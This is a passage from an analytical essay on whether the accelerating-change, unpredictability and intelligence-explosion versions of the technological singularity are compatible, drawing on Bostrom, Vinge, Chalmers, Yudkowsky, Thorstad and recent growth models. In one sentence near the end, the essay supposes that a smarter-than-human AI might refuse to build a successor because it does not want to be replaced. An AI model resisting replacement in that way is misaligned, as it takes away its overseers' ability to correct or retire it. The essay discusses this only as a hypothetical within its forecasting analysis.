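The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the 1998 commentators, thought it unfortunate that people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He was not at all sure that prediction would fail, even if superintelligence arrived and change became extremely fast.

Bostrom's first objection is practical. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can predict how present actions will affect it. There would then be no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a desirable way, since any attempt would be as likely to do harm as good.

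This shows that nobody can consistently hold the strong claim and also give advice about steering. It doesn't show that the claim is false, because a true claim can have depressing consequences. Vinge both held the claim and gave advice. In the 1993 essay he compares the Singularity to an avalanche, which people can trigger in different ways, and says that we have the freedom to set initial conditions that are "less inimical than others". He adds that the right nudge may not be clear, but if the outcome were literally unknowable, it would make no sense to talk about a right nudge.

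His second objection is a set of predictions, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed with one another, he expected economic reasoning to explain some of their behaviour. The most ambitious prediction starts from the values of the people who build the first one:

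1. The builders decide what the superintelligence values, or at least influence it.
2. A superintelligence has the technology to make the world conform to its values.
3. So anyone who knows what the builders will value knows roughly where the world will end up.

Bostrom thought that only a fairly small number of values were likely to be common among influential people at the time, so there should be only a fairly small number of destinations. He compared these destinations to tracks that events follow to the end once they are on one. He thought an AI whose sole purpose was to make park benches would turn the universe into park benches, and the only difficulty he saw was imagining why anyone would build it.

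Bostrom thought that posthumans could still, in one sense, be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, even though we could predict a lot about them. For example, we might know that a superintelligence wants to maximise pleasure, but be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would do that or imagine what the pleasure would feel like.

The first step is the weak point. Bostrom acknowledged that a superintelligence might end up with values its builders did not intend, but attributed this to a serious mistake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. If so, you can't infer what a system wants from its high intelligence and its builders' good intentions alone. You also need to know whether the builders succeeded in giving it the goals they intended.

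In the same paper, Bostrom offers a way round part of this problem. He argues that agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. For example, a machine whose goal is park benches and one whose goal is pleasure both need energy and materials. Arbital's article on Vingean uncertainty describes a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. An engineer who found superconducting cables in it could reasonably guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

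### Limits from physics

The physicist Michael Nielsen said in the same discussion that it was "ridiculous" to deny that people could make useful predictions about a world that AI dominates. He considered an event predictable to some extent whenever there is good reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody was certain who would win, but the evidence strongly favoured Clinton over Dole.

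By that standard, we can already make predictions from physics. Faster-than-light signals would let people send messages into the past, which is one reason to think that no technology will ever produce them. Sometimes physicists discover new limits in old theories. In 1982 two groups used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. If the proof is right, it applies to a superintelligence too. Vinge agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that such a mind could not attain.

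Knowing what a mind can't do still leaves an enormous range of things it might do. Nielsen himself was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, because people are so bad at forecasting their own.

### Finney's butterflies

The programmer Hal Finney questioned the common argument that we have no hope of understanding posthumans because we will be to them as insects are to us. Insects probably don't understand anything, in our sense of the word, so their failure to understand people is not a fair test. Finney proposed looking for whatever insects have in place of understanding and asking whether it fails when they meet humans.

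Finney suggested that insects have a model of the world built into their behaviour. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals, including humans, which helps it because some humans carry nets. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have models good enough to let them thrive among people, often to our detriment. These insects predict at most a tiny part of human behaviour, but they predict it in as much detail as they need. Finney concluded that people might likewise work out some simple truths about posthumans while missing nearly everything about their mental lives.

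The argument works against the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing about a greater one, but it is less reassuring about how well people would fare. Lice and cockroaches do well around people, but an insect that avoids large animals as predators is not prepared for people who drain its marsh to build on it. Evolution also had a very long time to fit insects to a world with large animals, while nobody has any experience of living with superintelligences. On the other hand, people can reason about minds unlike their own, which insects cannot do.

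### Knowing who will win

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the chess example. He asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better player than some ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only choose the best move they can find, so they will make the same guess for both. Believing that Kasparov is better doesn't change which moves the weak player predicts, but it does lead them to predict that he will win.

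His other example is a friend driving a passenger to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but can confidently predict that the car will arrive. The passenger doesn't need to know where in the city the journey starts, only that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route and knows the roads.

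Arbital illustrates the point with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5%. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. In any given position, you assign the same probabilities to RandomBlue's moves as to Deep Blue's, but you expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue.

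When RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably blundered and your prospects improve, whereas when Deep Blue makes one, it has probably seen something you missed and you should expect to lose sooner. A perfect reasoner could work out the result from the list of likely moves alone, by following every line of play to its end. People can't do that, so knowing what Deep Blue is trying to achieve helps them predict the result better than they could from their guesses about its moves alone.

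The chess example therefore undermines the strong claim. As a chess program improves, a human opponent becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. LessWrong's short reference entry *Event Horizon Thesis* concludes more generally that if we can predict a superintelligence's goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, though perhaps not how.

### What is left of the strong claim

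Predicting the outcome is especially useful in chess because the goal is public and the result is nearly all that anyone cares about. Outside games, the method matters as well. A passenger who knows that the car will reach the airport doesn't know how many red lights the driver will run on the way. Yampolskiy makes the same point about AI, arguing that there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal and that most of them are unsafe. He adds that for many real tasks people can state the goal only vaguely, as in "make the world better". A forecast that a superintelligence will achieve such a vague goal has almost no content.

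So the strong claim is partly right. In any domain too complex for perfect play, people cannot reliably predict the exact actions of a much smarter mind, and they will often fail to foresee the side effects of those actions. If they don't know its goals, they also cannot predict most outcomes, except those that follow from physics or from the intermediate goals that Bostrom describes.

A defender of the full claim might reply that a greater mind would overturn known science. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people in the tenth century could not have imagined all the strategies available in the twentieth, although both had the same sort of brain, so it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. This is a reasonable warning, but it applies to some subjects much more than others. Chemists know in detail why no ordinary reagent will turn lead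 into gold, but nobody understands human psychology nearly as well, so a superintelligence might well find methods of persuasion that nobody had thought of.

Chess offers some evidence about how alien a superhuman player is. AlphaZero, a later program than Deep Blue, learned without studying any human games. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that it would easily beat all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day. Some of its moves are beyond their comprehension, but most of its play agrees with theory that people had already worked out. Chess players had centuries to develop that theory under fixed rules, so this is about as favourable a test of human prediction as possible. Still, the agreement shows that people understood far more of superhuman chess than a flatworm could understand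 of opera.

How much people can predict also depends on what they build. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who suggest that people might foresee the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design, or choose among consequences by choosing among designs. Bostrom thought the strong claim took away people's reason to plan, and this would restore it. Foreseeing or choosing the consequences gets harder if the agent designs a successor smarter than itself, because the agent then has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, just as its own builders had to.

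## The claim that smarter minds will build still smarter ones

The third claim is that an agent that can design a smarter successor may start a chain, because the successor can try to do the same. Yudkowsky's core claim, in his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence feeds back into its own source. One of his examples, which doesn't involve AI, is that people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces. The strong claim adds that the feedback runs away and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

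### Good's argument, step by step

Good needed only two sentences for the argument. With one missing step filled in, it goes like this:

1. Somebody builds a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities, including the design of machines.
2. So this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. People designed this machine, so it can design one better than itself.
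4. The same is true of each successor, and the chain leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good went straight from the second step to the explosion, and the philosopher David Chalmers added the third step in *The Singularity* (2010). The second step is open to doubt because designing a computer takes thousands of people, and a machine could outdo each of them without outdoing all of them together. The fourth step is the weakest because "better" might mean only slightly better. If each machine improves on the last by less and less, the total improvement may stay small even if the chain never ends.

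Good addressed the size of the steps in replying to B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. The factor of two is a guess, but the idea behind it is reasonable, because nothing suggests that machine design gets abruptly harder at the human level.

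In his paper, Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but none of the four steps depends on that forecast. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers, including Chalmers, often quote the sentence without that condition.

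### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers divides the argument into stages, so that an opponent has to say which one fails. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He has three premises:

- There will be AI before long.
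- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops a system from using an ability it has, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers limits the term this way because the argument would be trivial if a defeater could be anything that prevented superintelligence.

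For the first premise, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how they do it. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds, but nobody knows how to improve it to make geniuses. A perfect simulation of a brain has the same drawback, since simulating the brain more accurately doesn't make it cleverer. But if people create human-level intelligence with a learning algorithm, they can probably improve the algorithm.

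The third premise is Good's explosion, which depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence keeps rising but levels off about 21% above the starting point.

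These percentages assume that intelligence can be measured. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of the same ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. That ability must also bring with it others that people care about, such as skill in science, because an explosion in programming ability alone would be much less important.

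### A chain reaction in numbers

In his strong claim, Yudkowsky compares the process to nuclear fission. If each improvement triggers an average of *k* further improvements of the same size, one initial improvement leads to *k* more, which lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*). The table shows the total number of improvements after a given number of rounds, counting the initial one as the first round.

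| *k* | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 39.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | no limit |

At *k* = 1 or above, the total grows until something physical stops it. Below 1, it has a ceiling, though it may be a high one. After ten rounds, a process with *k* = 0.99 looks almost the same as one with *k* = 1, so it would be hard to tell from the early rounds whether a real process would level off.

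In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates the threshold with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. In this example, *k* was the average number of neutrons each neutron led to. When Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches, *k* reached 1.0006 and the radiation doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from the later breakdown of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons emitted immediately had been enough to bring *k* to 1.0006 on their own, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

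With *k* = 1.0006, both reactions take about 1,155 rounds to double. The second is 1,200 times as fast only because its rounds are shorter. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that minds behave like uranium. He points out that an AI that wanted to improve might look for ways round an obstacle, whereas a pile of uranium doesn't try to push the control rod back out.

### Time, difficulty and hardware

The chain-reaction model counts rounds but leaves out how long they take. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the duration of a round the generation time and thinks that researchers have neglected it. If every generation of AI is ten times as capable as the last but takes three months to produce, capability grows ten-thousandfold in a year, which is still finite. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date, as some models predict, only if the generation time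 shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". Either could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, human-level machines design faster computers and then run on them. If doubling their speed takes two years of their own working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one and the next six months. The machines keep getting faster but need not become more intelligent.

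The model also keeps *k* fixed, although improvements may get harder to find. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which each equal step in performance takes many times more computing power than the one before. People might build machines as clever as von Neumann and find that millions of them accomplish little more than one. In his middle case, "combustion", AI speeds up the world economy only gradually, because any one machine contributes so little compared with billions of people. Yudkowsky favours the third case, a full explosion. As evidence against the fizzle, he says that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had for the previous step. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it is better evidence of how hard it is to improve brains by natural selection than of how hard it is to improve software by design.

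Hardware complicates the model because some improvements take effect much sooner than others. An AI could rewrite its own code or rent more computers immediately, but a new chip factory would take years. Like a chain reaction that depends on Fermi's late neutrons, a process that depends on these slow improvements can be self-sustaining and still be slow. In the explosion Yudkowsky describes, the quick improvements make the AI capable enough to invent faster ways of making the slow ones.

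The intelligence explosion is a claim about a mechanism, and the mechanism doesn't imply a date or a smooth curve. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that the path need not be a smooth exponential. The mechanism alone doesn't imply a speed either, as Fermi's reactor illustrates. Very fast growth can also have other causes. Hanson has modelled an economy that is run by simulated human brains and doubles in size every few months. Yudkowsky doesn't count it as an intelligence explosion, because nobody in the model is smarter than a human or tries to build anyone who is.

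### Do the returns run out?

Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He suggests that the gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Thorstad makes two criticisms of this example, and both seem right. First, the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds. Second, Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since plenty of very intelligent people couldn't have designed a computer.

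Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that growth will then keep accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. That is a fair demand of Yudkowsky's strong claim, but the core claim, that there is some feedback, is not extraordinary. Thorstad also gives four reasons to expect growth to slow down.

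**Ideas get harder to find.** Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort as at the start. Thorstad adds that smarter researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem. He uses the same figures against Bostrom, who argued in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* that intelligence might get easier to improve as it rises. Bostrom's illustration assumed that computers had kept doubling in power with roughly constant effort, when the effort had actually grown.

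The best reply is that all this is true, but the number of researchers also grows in an intelligence explosion. The outcome depends on which grows faster, the difficulty or the workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express this balance as the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress fades when *r* is below 1, keeps a steady pace when it is exactly 1, and accelerates when it is above 1.

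Thorstad's own example shows how high *r* can be despite diminishing returns. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about twenty-one times, while effort rose eighteenfold, which is a little more than four doublings. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give the same ratio for computing power per dollar in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, but warn that it would be lower if only the thinking increased and not the laboratories and equipment.

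For AI software the margin is much smaller. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues gave a best estimate for *r* of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, cite newer work by Ho and Whitfill with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. In the simplest version of the model, where twice as many researchers do twice as much in a year, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 11% less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, 28% less if it is 1.9, and 19% more if it is 0.8. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at the estimated levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about eighteen months.

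Given these estimates, diminishing returns no longer look like a good reason to think that an explosion can't start, though the uncertainty still includes values of *r* below 1. They remain a good reason to think that it might end early. Every estimate comes from past research, and Thorstad's objection to the Turing example also applies here, because returns measured on one part of a curve may not hold for the rest.

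**One slow part can limit the speed of a whole process.** If engineers could make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but couldn't speed up the rest, the process would become only ten times as fast. That would still fit a decade of progress into a year, but it wouldn't lead to growth without limit. The most likely slow part is testing ideas, which takes large amounts of computing power. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The available data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest AI systems, but it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. They also say that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

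**Physics sets limits.** Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that there must be limits but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop near them. These positions are compatible, because the limits may be far above human intelligence and growth may still slow well before reaching them.

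**Growth in computing power is not the same as growth in intelligence.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves similarly, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

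One reply is that this depends on the scale. In chess, a fixed difference in rating points means fixed odds of winning, so a steady rise in rating can take a player from hopeless to unbeatable. But Thorstad's objection does expose a gap in the recent models. Ord points out that many of them measure how efficiently an AI of a given ability can run, so they describe an explosion of labour, in which better software lets the same computers run more copies of an AI researcher. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level and if it needs no more computing power to run than it does today. Those researchers would not amount to a superintelligence, though they might build one. Ord regards these models as something like a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on becoming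 more intelligent, but he says that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

### Three loops

Good wrote as though the machine's whole design would improve at once. Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, divide the process into three feedback loops: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chip factories.

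They expect the software loop to close first. The work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data themselves and have direct access to their own staff's working methods. Companies also have the strongest incentive to automate this work, because better software brings the quickest returns. Chip design is mostly thinking too, but specialists at other firms pass much of the knowledge from master to apprentice, and testing a design requires physical experiments. Factories come last in their forecast because they require capable robots and many kinds of manual work, from mining to construction.

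The later loops would probably add to the earlier ones rather than replace them, which gives three kinds of explosion. The table shows the room for growth in "effective compute", where halving the computing that software needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

| Explosion | Loops needed | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | software | training a new model: about three months | about 50% | 10¹² |
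| AI-technology | software and chip design | getting new chips into production: many months | about 75% | 10¹⁸ |
| Full-stack | all three | building factories: years | about 90% | 10²³ |

The odds apply only if AI has already taken over all the work in question, and they leave out regulation and war. Davidson and colleagues call the numbers very rough. The pattern is more informative than the figures, and it shows that the explosion that could start soonest is also the most likely to die out. The full-stack version is the most likely to last, though it would begin slowly. Robots that can build everything needed to make more robots double their own workforce almost by definition, as long as raw materials hold out.

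The room for growth looks smaller when measured by ability. In recent years, a jump like the one from the language model GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, has taken about a thousand times as much effective compute. The trillionfold improvement in the software row would therefore amount to about four such jumps. This fits Thorstad's point that ability grows much more slowly than computing, but it leaves open whether four jumps would be enough for superintelligence.

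The kind of explosion also affects who would be in control. A software explosion would need only existing chips, so a single company or country, most likely the United States, might pull far ahead. The full-stack version would need mines, power stations and factories in many countries, and Davidson and colleagues think that China and the Gulf states would be more likely to play a large part.

In their "bumpy" scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after about a thousandfold improvement. Progress then has to wait for better chips and more factories, and the later explosions start slowly before becoming extremely fast.

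## Whether the three claims can be true together

Yudkowsky's core and strong claims come from *Three Major Singularity Schools*, which he published in September 2007 on the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He observes there that the three core claims support each other, while the three strong claims tend to contradict each other. He found it "very annoying" when people mashed them all up into "Singularity paste".

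He presented the same division that month at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) quotes him as saying that the schools "don't imply each other or require each other" but do support each other.

Evidence for one of the core claims is some evidence for the others. If progress is speeding up, technology that improves on human intelligence should arrive sooner than people expect. Smarter minds would then speed up progress further and make the future harder to predict.

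But each can also hold without the others. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge imagined explaining in 2050 why no superhuman intelligence had appeared. The most likely barrier he could think of was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a rule that software can improve only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under this rule, each doubling of hardware power adds the same amount to what software can do, so making hardware a thousand times more powerful adds that amount only about ten times. Vinge didn't claim that the rule was true, and he admitted he had no measure of how effective software is. If it were true, computers could keep getting faster along a smooth curve without ever matching a human mind.

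The table compares the claims in pairs, first with both in their core form and then with both in their strong form.

| Pair | Both core claims | Both strong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change and the event horizon | Compatible | Contradictory for forecasts beyond smarter-than-human AI |
| Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion | Compatible | Unlikely to be true together, but not contradictory |
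| The event horizon and the intelligence explosion | Compatible | Contradictory, because the explosion is itself a forecast |

### Smooth curves and an unpredictable future

Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Doing this contradicts the strong event horizon thesis, because it requires predicting what a mind smarter than one's own will do.

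Yudkowsky's strong version of accelerating change says that people can predict when technology will cross key thresholds, such as the creation of AI. A forecaster who predicted only the date of AI's creation would not contradict the event horizon thesis.

Kurzweil's forecasts continue past that point. His best-known one puts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and machines may be smarter than people during the sixteen years between. His longer forecasts depend even more on the years after 2029. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as he assumed in 2001, less than 1% of the progress he predicted for the twenty-first century comes before 2029. Anyone who accepted the strong event horizon thesis would have to reject his predictions about the rest.

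The strong version of accelerating change says that technology follows smooth curves and that people can therefore predict it. The event horizon thesis contradicts only the second part, so the first could still be true. It is logically possible that technology will follow Kurzweil's curve until 2099 even though no one today has good reason to expect it, but that possibility doesn't help a forecaster.

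### Smooth curves and a runaway loop

Extending the old curve to 2099 also conflicts with the strong version of the intelligence explosion. In that version, smarter minds move progress from the timescale of neurons to that of transistors, so progress should be faster than on any curve that human engineers produced. At the Summit, according to Bailey, Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine a brain running a million times faster, which could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Such a brain could do two years' thinking, the time between doublings under Moore's law, in about a minute.

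Yudkowsky once put this problem to Kurzweil in person, according to his own account, which a blogger quotes in *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Kurzweil's graph of Moore's law marked the points when a $1,000 computer would be as powerful as a human brain, a thousand times as powerful and a billion times as powerful. Yudkowsky asked why all three points followed the same historical trend. If computing power doubles every year, the thousandfold gain takes ten years and the billionfold gain thirty, whether people or superhuman machines do the research.

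Kurzweil's partial answer is that machines take over the research when people become too slow to keep the trend going. This explains why the curve might not flatten, but not why it wouldn't get steeper. The eighteenfold rise in research effort that kept Moore's law going until 2014 averaged only about 7% a year. For the trend to continue unchanged, the machines' research effort would have to keep growing at about that rate. If they suddenly did the work of millions of extra researchers, progress should speed up, unless something else held it back, such as the time it takes to build factories.

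Both claims could be true only if the extra research effort and the obstacles cancelled out, which would be quite a coincidence.

Hanson thought the historical evidence for such a speed-up was poor. Vinge had suggested that progress would be much faster once machines could run simulations faster than brains do, and Hanson took this to mean that faster processors bring faster progress. He pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed. He added that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress, at least by economists' usual measures.

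Yudkowsky also doubted that faster computers had made much difference so far. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asks what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998. He thinks it would be "way off base" to expect progress to fall back to its 1998 level. He thinks it would be equally wrong to predict that Moore's law would run ten times as fast if the engineers had computers from 2018.

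Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. One could conclude that the historical trend already includes the feedback loop, and that there is no obvious reason to expect a break. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft: What is the Singularity?*, a 2011 LessWrong discussion, made a similar point. The commenter argued that a partnership in which machines gradually take over more of the work leads to a different growth curve than a scenario in which computers reach human level and suddenly take over.

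This is a good argument against a sharp break, but not against a steeper curve. If people are the only slow part of research, giving machines half the work doubles its speed, while giving them 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Most of the speed-up comes at the end, when the human share is small. Decades of steady growth with people doing much of the work are therefore weak evidence of what will happen when they do almost none.

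### An unpredictable future and a runaway loop

Yudkowsky doesn't explain the conflict between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, either in his 2099 example or elsewhere in the essay, but his definitions are enough to work it out.

The strong version of the intelligence explosion claim is that, once smarter-than-human minds exist, improvements will keep multiplying and intelligence will rise rapidly, leading to minds "orders of magnitude more powerful than human". If the future after the first such mind is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can know that any of this will happen.

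The explosion also depends on whether the first smarter-than-human mind decides to design a successor. It might have no interest in doing so, or refuse because it doesn't want to be replaced. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to assume that it will design one, and is therefore predicting the behaviour of a mind smarter than their own.

Using probabilities doesn't always get the forecaster round this. A weak chess player who has no idea what a better one will do can give each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky points out that these probabilities are accurate in one sense, since exactly one of the 37 moves happens. But the forecast is useless, because it doesn't favour any move over another.

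If the strong event horizon thesis is true, forecasters have no more reason to expect an intelligence explosion than a slow rise, or no rise at all. Anyone who expects machine intelligence to rise quickly to far above the human level claims to know more than the thesis allows.

One possible reply is that prediction fails only once superintelligence exists. The explosion claim would then cover how the world gets there and the event horizon claim would cover what follows, so the two would fit together quite well. However, Yudkowsky's strong claim places the horizon at the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, which is where the explosion begins.

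### Ways to reconcile the strong claims

The simplest compromise is to use the trend curves to predict change only until smarter-than-human AI arrives. Vinge did roughly this in 1993, when he used the hardware trend to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive but not to predict what would follow. This removes the two conflicts that involve accelerating change, but not the one between the limit of prediction and the intelligence explosion.

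Another approach is to predict how capable the machines will be but not what they will do. Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability covers only the specific actions of a smarter system, so it doesn't rule out a forecast of computing power. Kurzweil's forecasts are mostly of this kind. When Google's Peter Norvig objected at the Summit that world output had grown at a steady 1.6% a year for a century, Kurzweil replied that his projections of accelerating progress were generally about information technology.

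Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives a simple example of a forecast that skips the intermediate steps. A coin starts with heads showing and turns over once a minute. We can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing each turn. A growth formula likewise gives a figure for 2045 as easily as one for next year.

But the coin's rule holds only if nobody interferes with the coin. Once smarter minds do the research, the growth of computing power depends on what they choose to work on, so forecasting capability requires at least a rough forecast of their behaviour. Bostrom's argument about intermediate goals gives some reason to expect growth to continue, because minds with many different aims would all find more computing power useful, but it doesn't establish how fast that growth would be.

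Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion could also both be true if the first describes hardware and the second software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a runaway in which AI systems become dramatically more capable through better software alone. Chips could then stay on their usual trend while the programs running on them improved much faster. Kurzweil would be right about how much computing $1,000 buys, but forecasts of machine intelligence based on that figure would be far too low.

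Finally, the intelligence explosion might be slow enough to look like the trend of accelerating change. A writer for the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy argues that exponential growth need not be an explosion. Savings at 1% interest and computing power growing at 60% a year both grow exponentially, but the savings take about seventy years to double and the computing power takes about eighteen months.

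Some recent forecasts of an explosion are close to Kurzweil's curve. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If progress doubles in speed every decade, as Kurzweil assumed, the ten years from about 2028 to 2038 would already bring as much progress as a century at the rate of the year 2000. Measured at the rate of 2025, that decade would begin around 2053. Someone living through it might find it hard to tell whether the trend had continued or an explosion had begun.

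The two forecasts would still differ in their causes. If nobody managed to build AI that could replace researchers, the Forethought prediction would not apply, but Kurzweil's curve would still imply the same progress from some other source. A slow explosion is also consistent with only part of Yudkowsky's strong claim. Each improvement could still trigger more than one further improvement, but there would be no sudden surge at the speed of transistors.

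### Does anyone hold all three strong claims?

Another commenter on the FAQ draft had the impression that many versions of the Singularity are hybrids of these claims, and gave Kurzweil's as an example. His version includes AI as a major point, and *The Singularity Is Near* has passages on the problem of prediction that come close to Vinge's view.

Kurzweil's combination of the three claims is consistent, whether or not his dates are right. He makes a strong claim about accelerating change and modest ones about the limit of prediction and the intelligence explosion. He expects machines to improve themselves, but sees this as the way the acceleration continues. In the 2005 talk, Vinge listed Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute.

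Vinge's 1993 essay combines accelerating progress in hardware, an intelligence explosion and a limit beyond which the future can't be predicted. But Vinge also predicts that the explosion will probably be faster than any previous technical revolution, and that developments once thought a million years away will likely happen in the next century. Taken literally, the limit on prediction would rule out both of these claims.

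Vinge seems to have known this. In 1998 he warned readers that his conjectures were not consistent with one another, and called this natural for scenarios. On 15 September that year, in a message that Hanson forwarded, he ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, though he called it "really foolish" to bet. He ranked a very sudden takeoff from networks of many small computers first, and no singularity at all second, because engineers might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Ranking outcomes this way was consistent only with the milder claim he had settled on that month, that progress would become less understandable.

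Yudkowsky defends the strong version of the intelligence explosion but not that of the event horizon. In a 2007 talk, he said the effect on the world would depend on exactly what kind of minds went through the tipping point. He was working on how to keep an AI's goals stable while it modified itself, so that its builders would "have some idea of what will happen as a result". This work would be pointless if the future were absolutely unpredictable.

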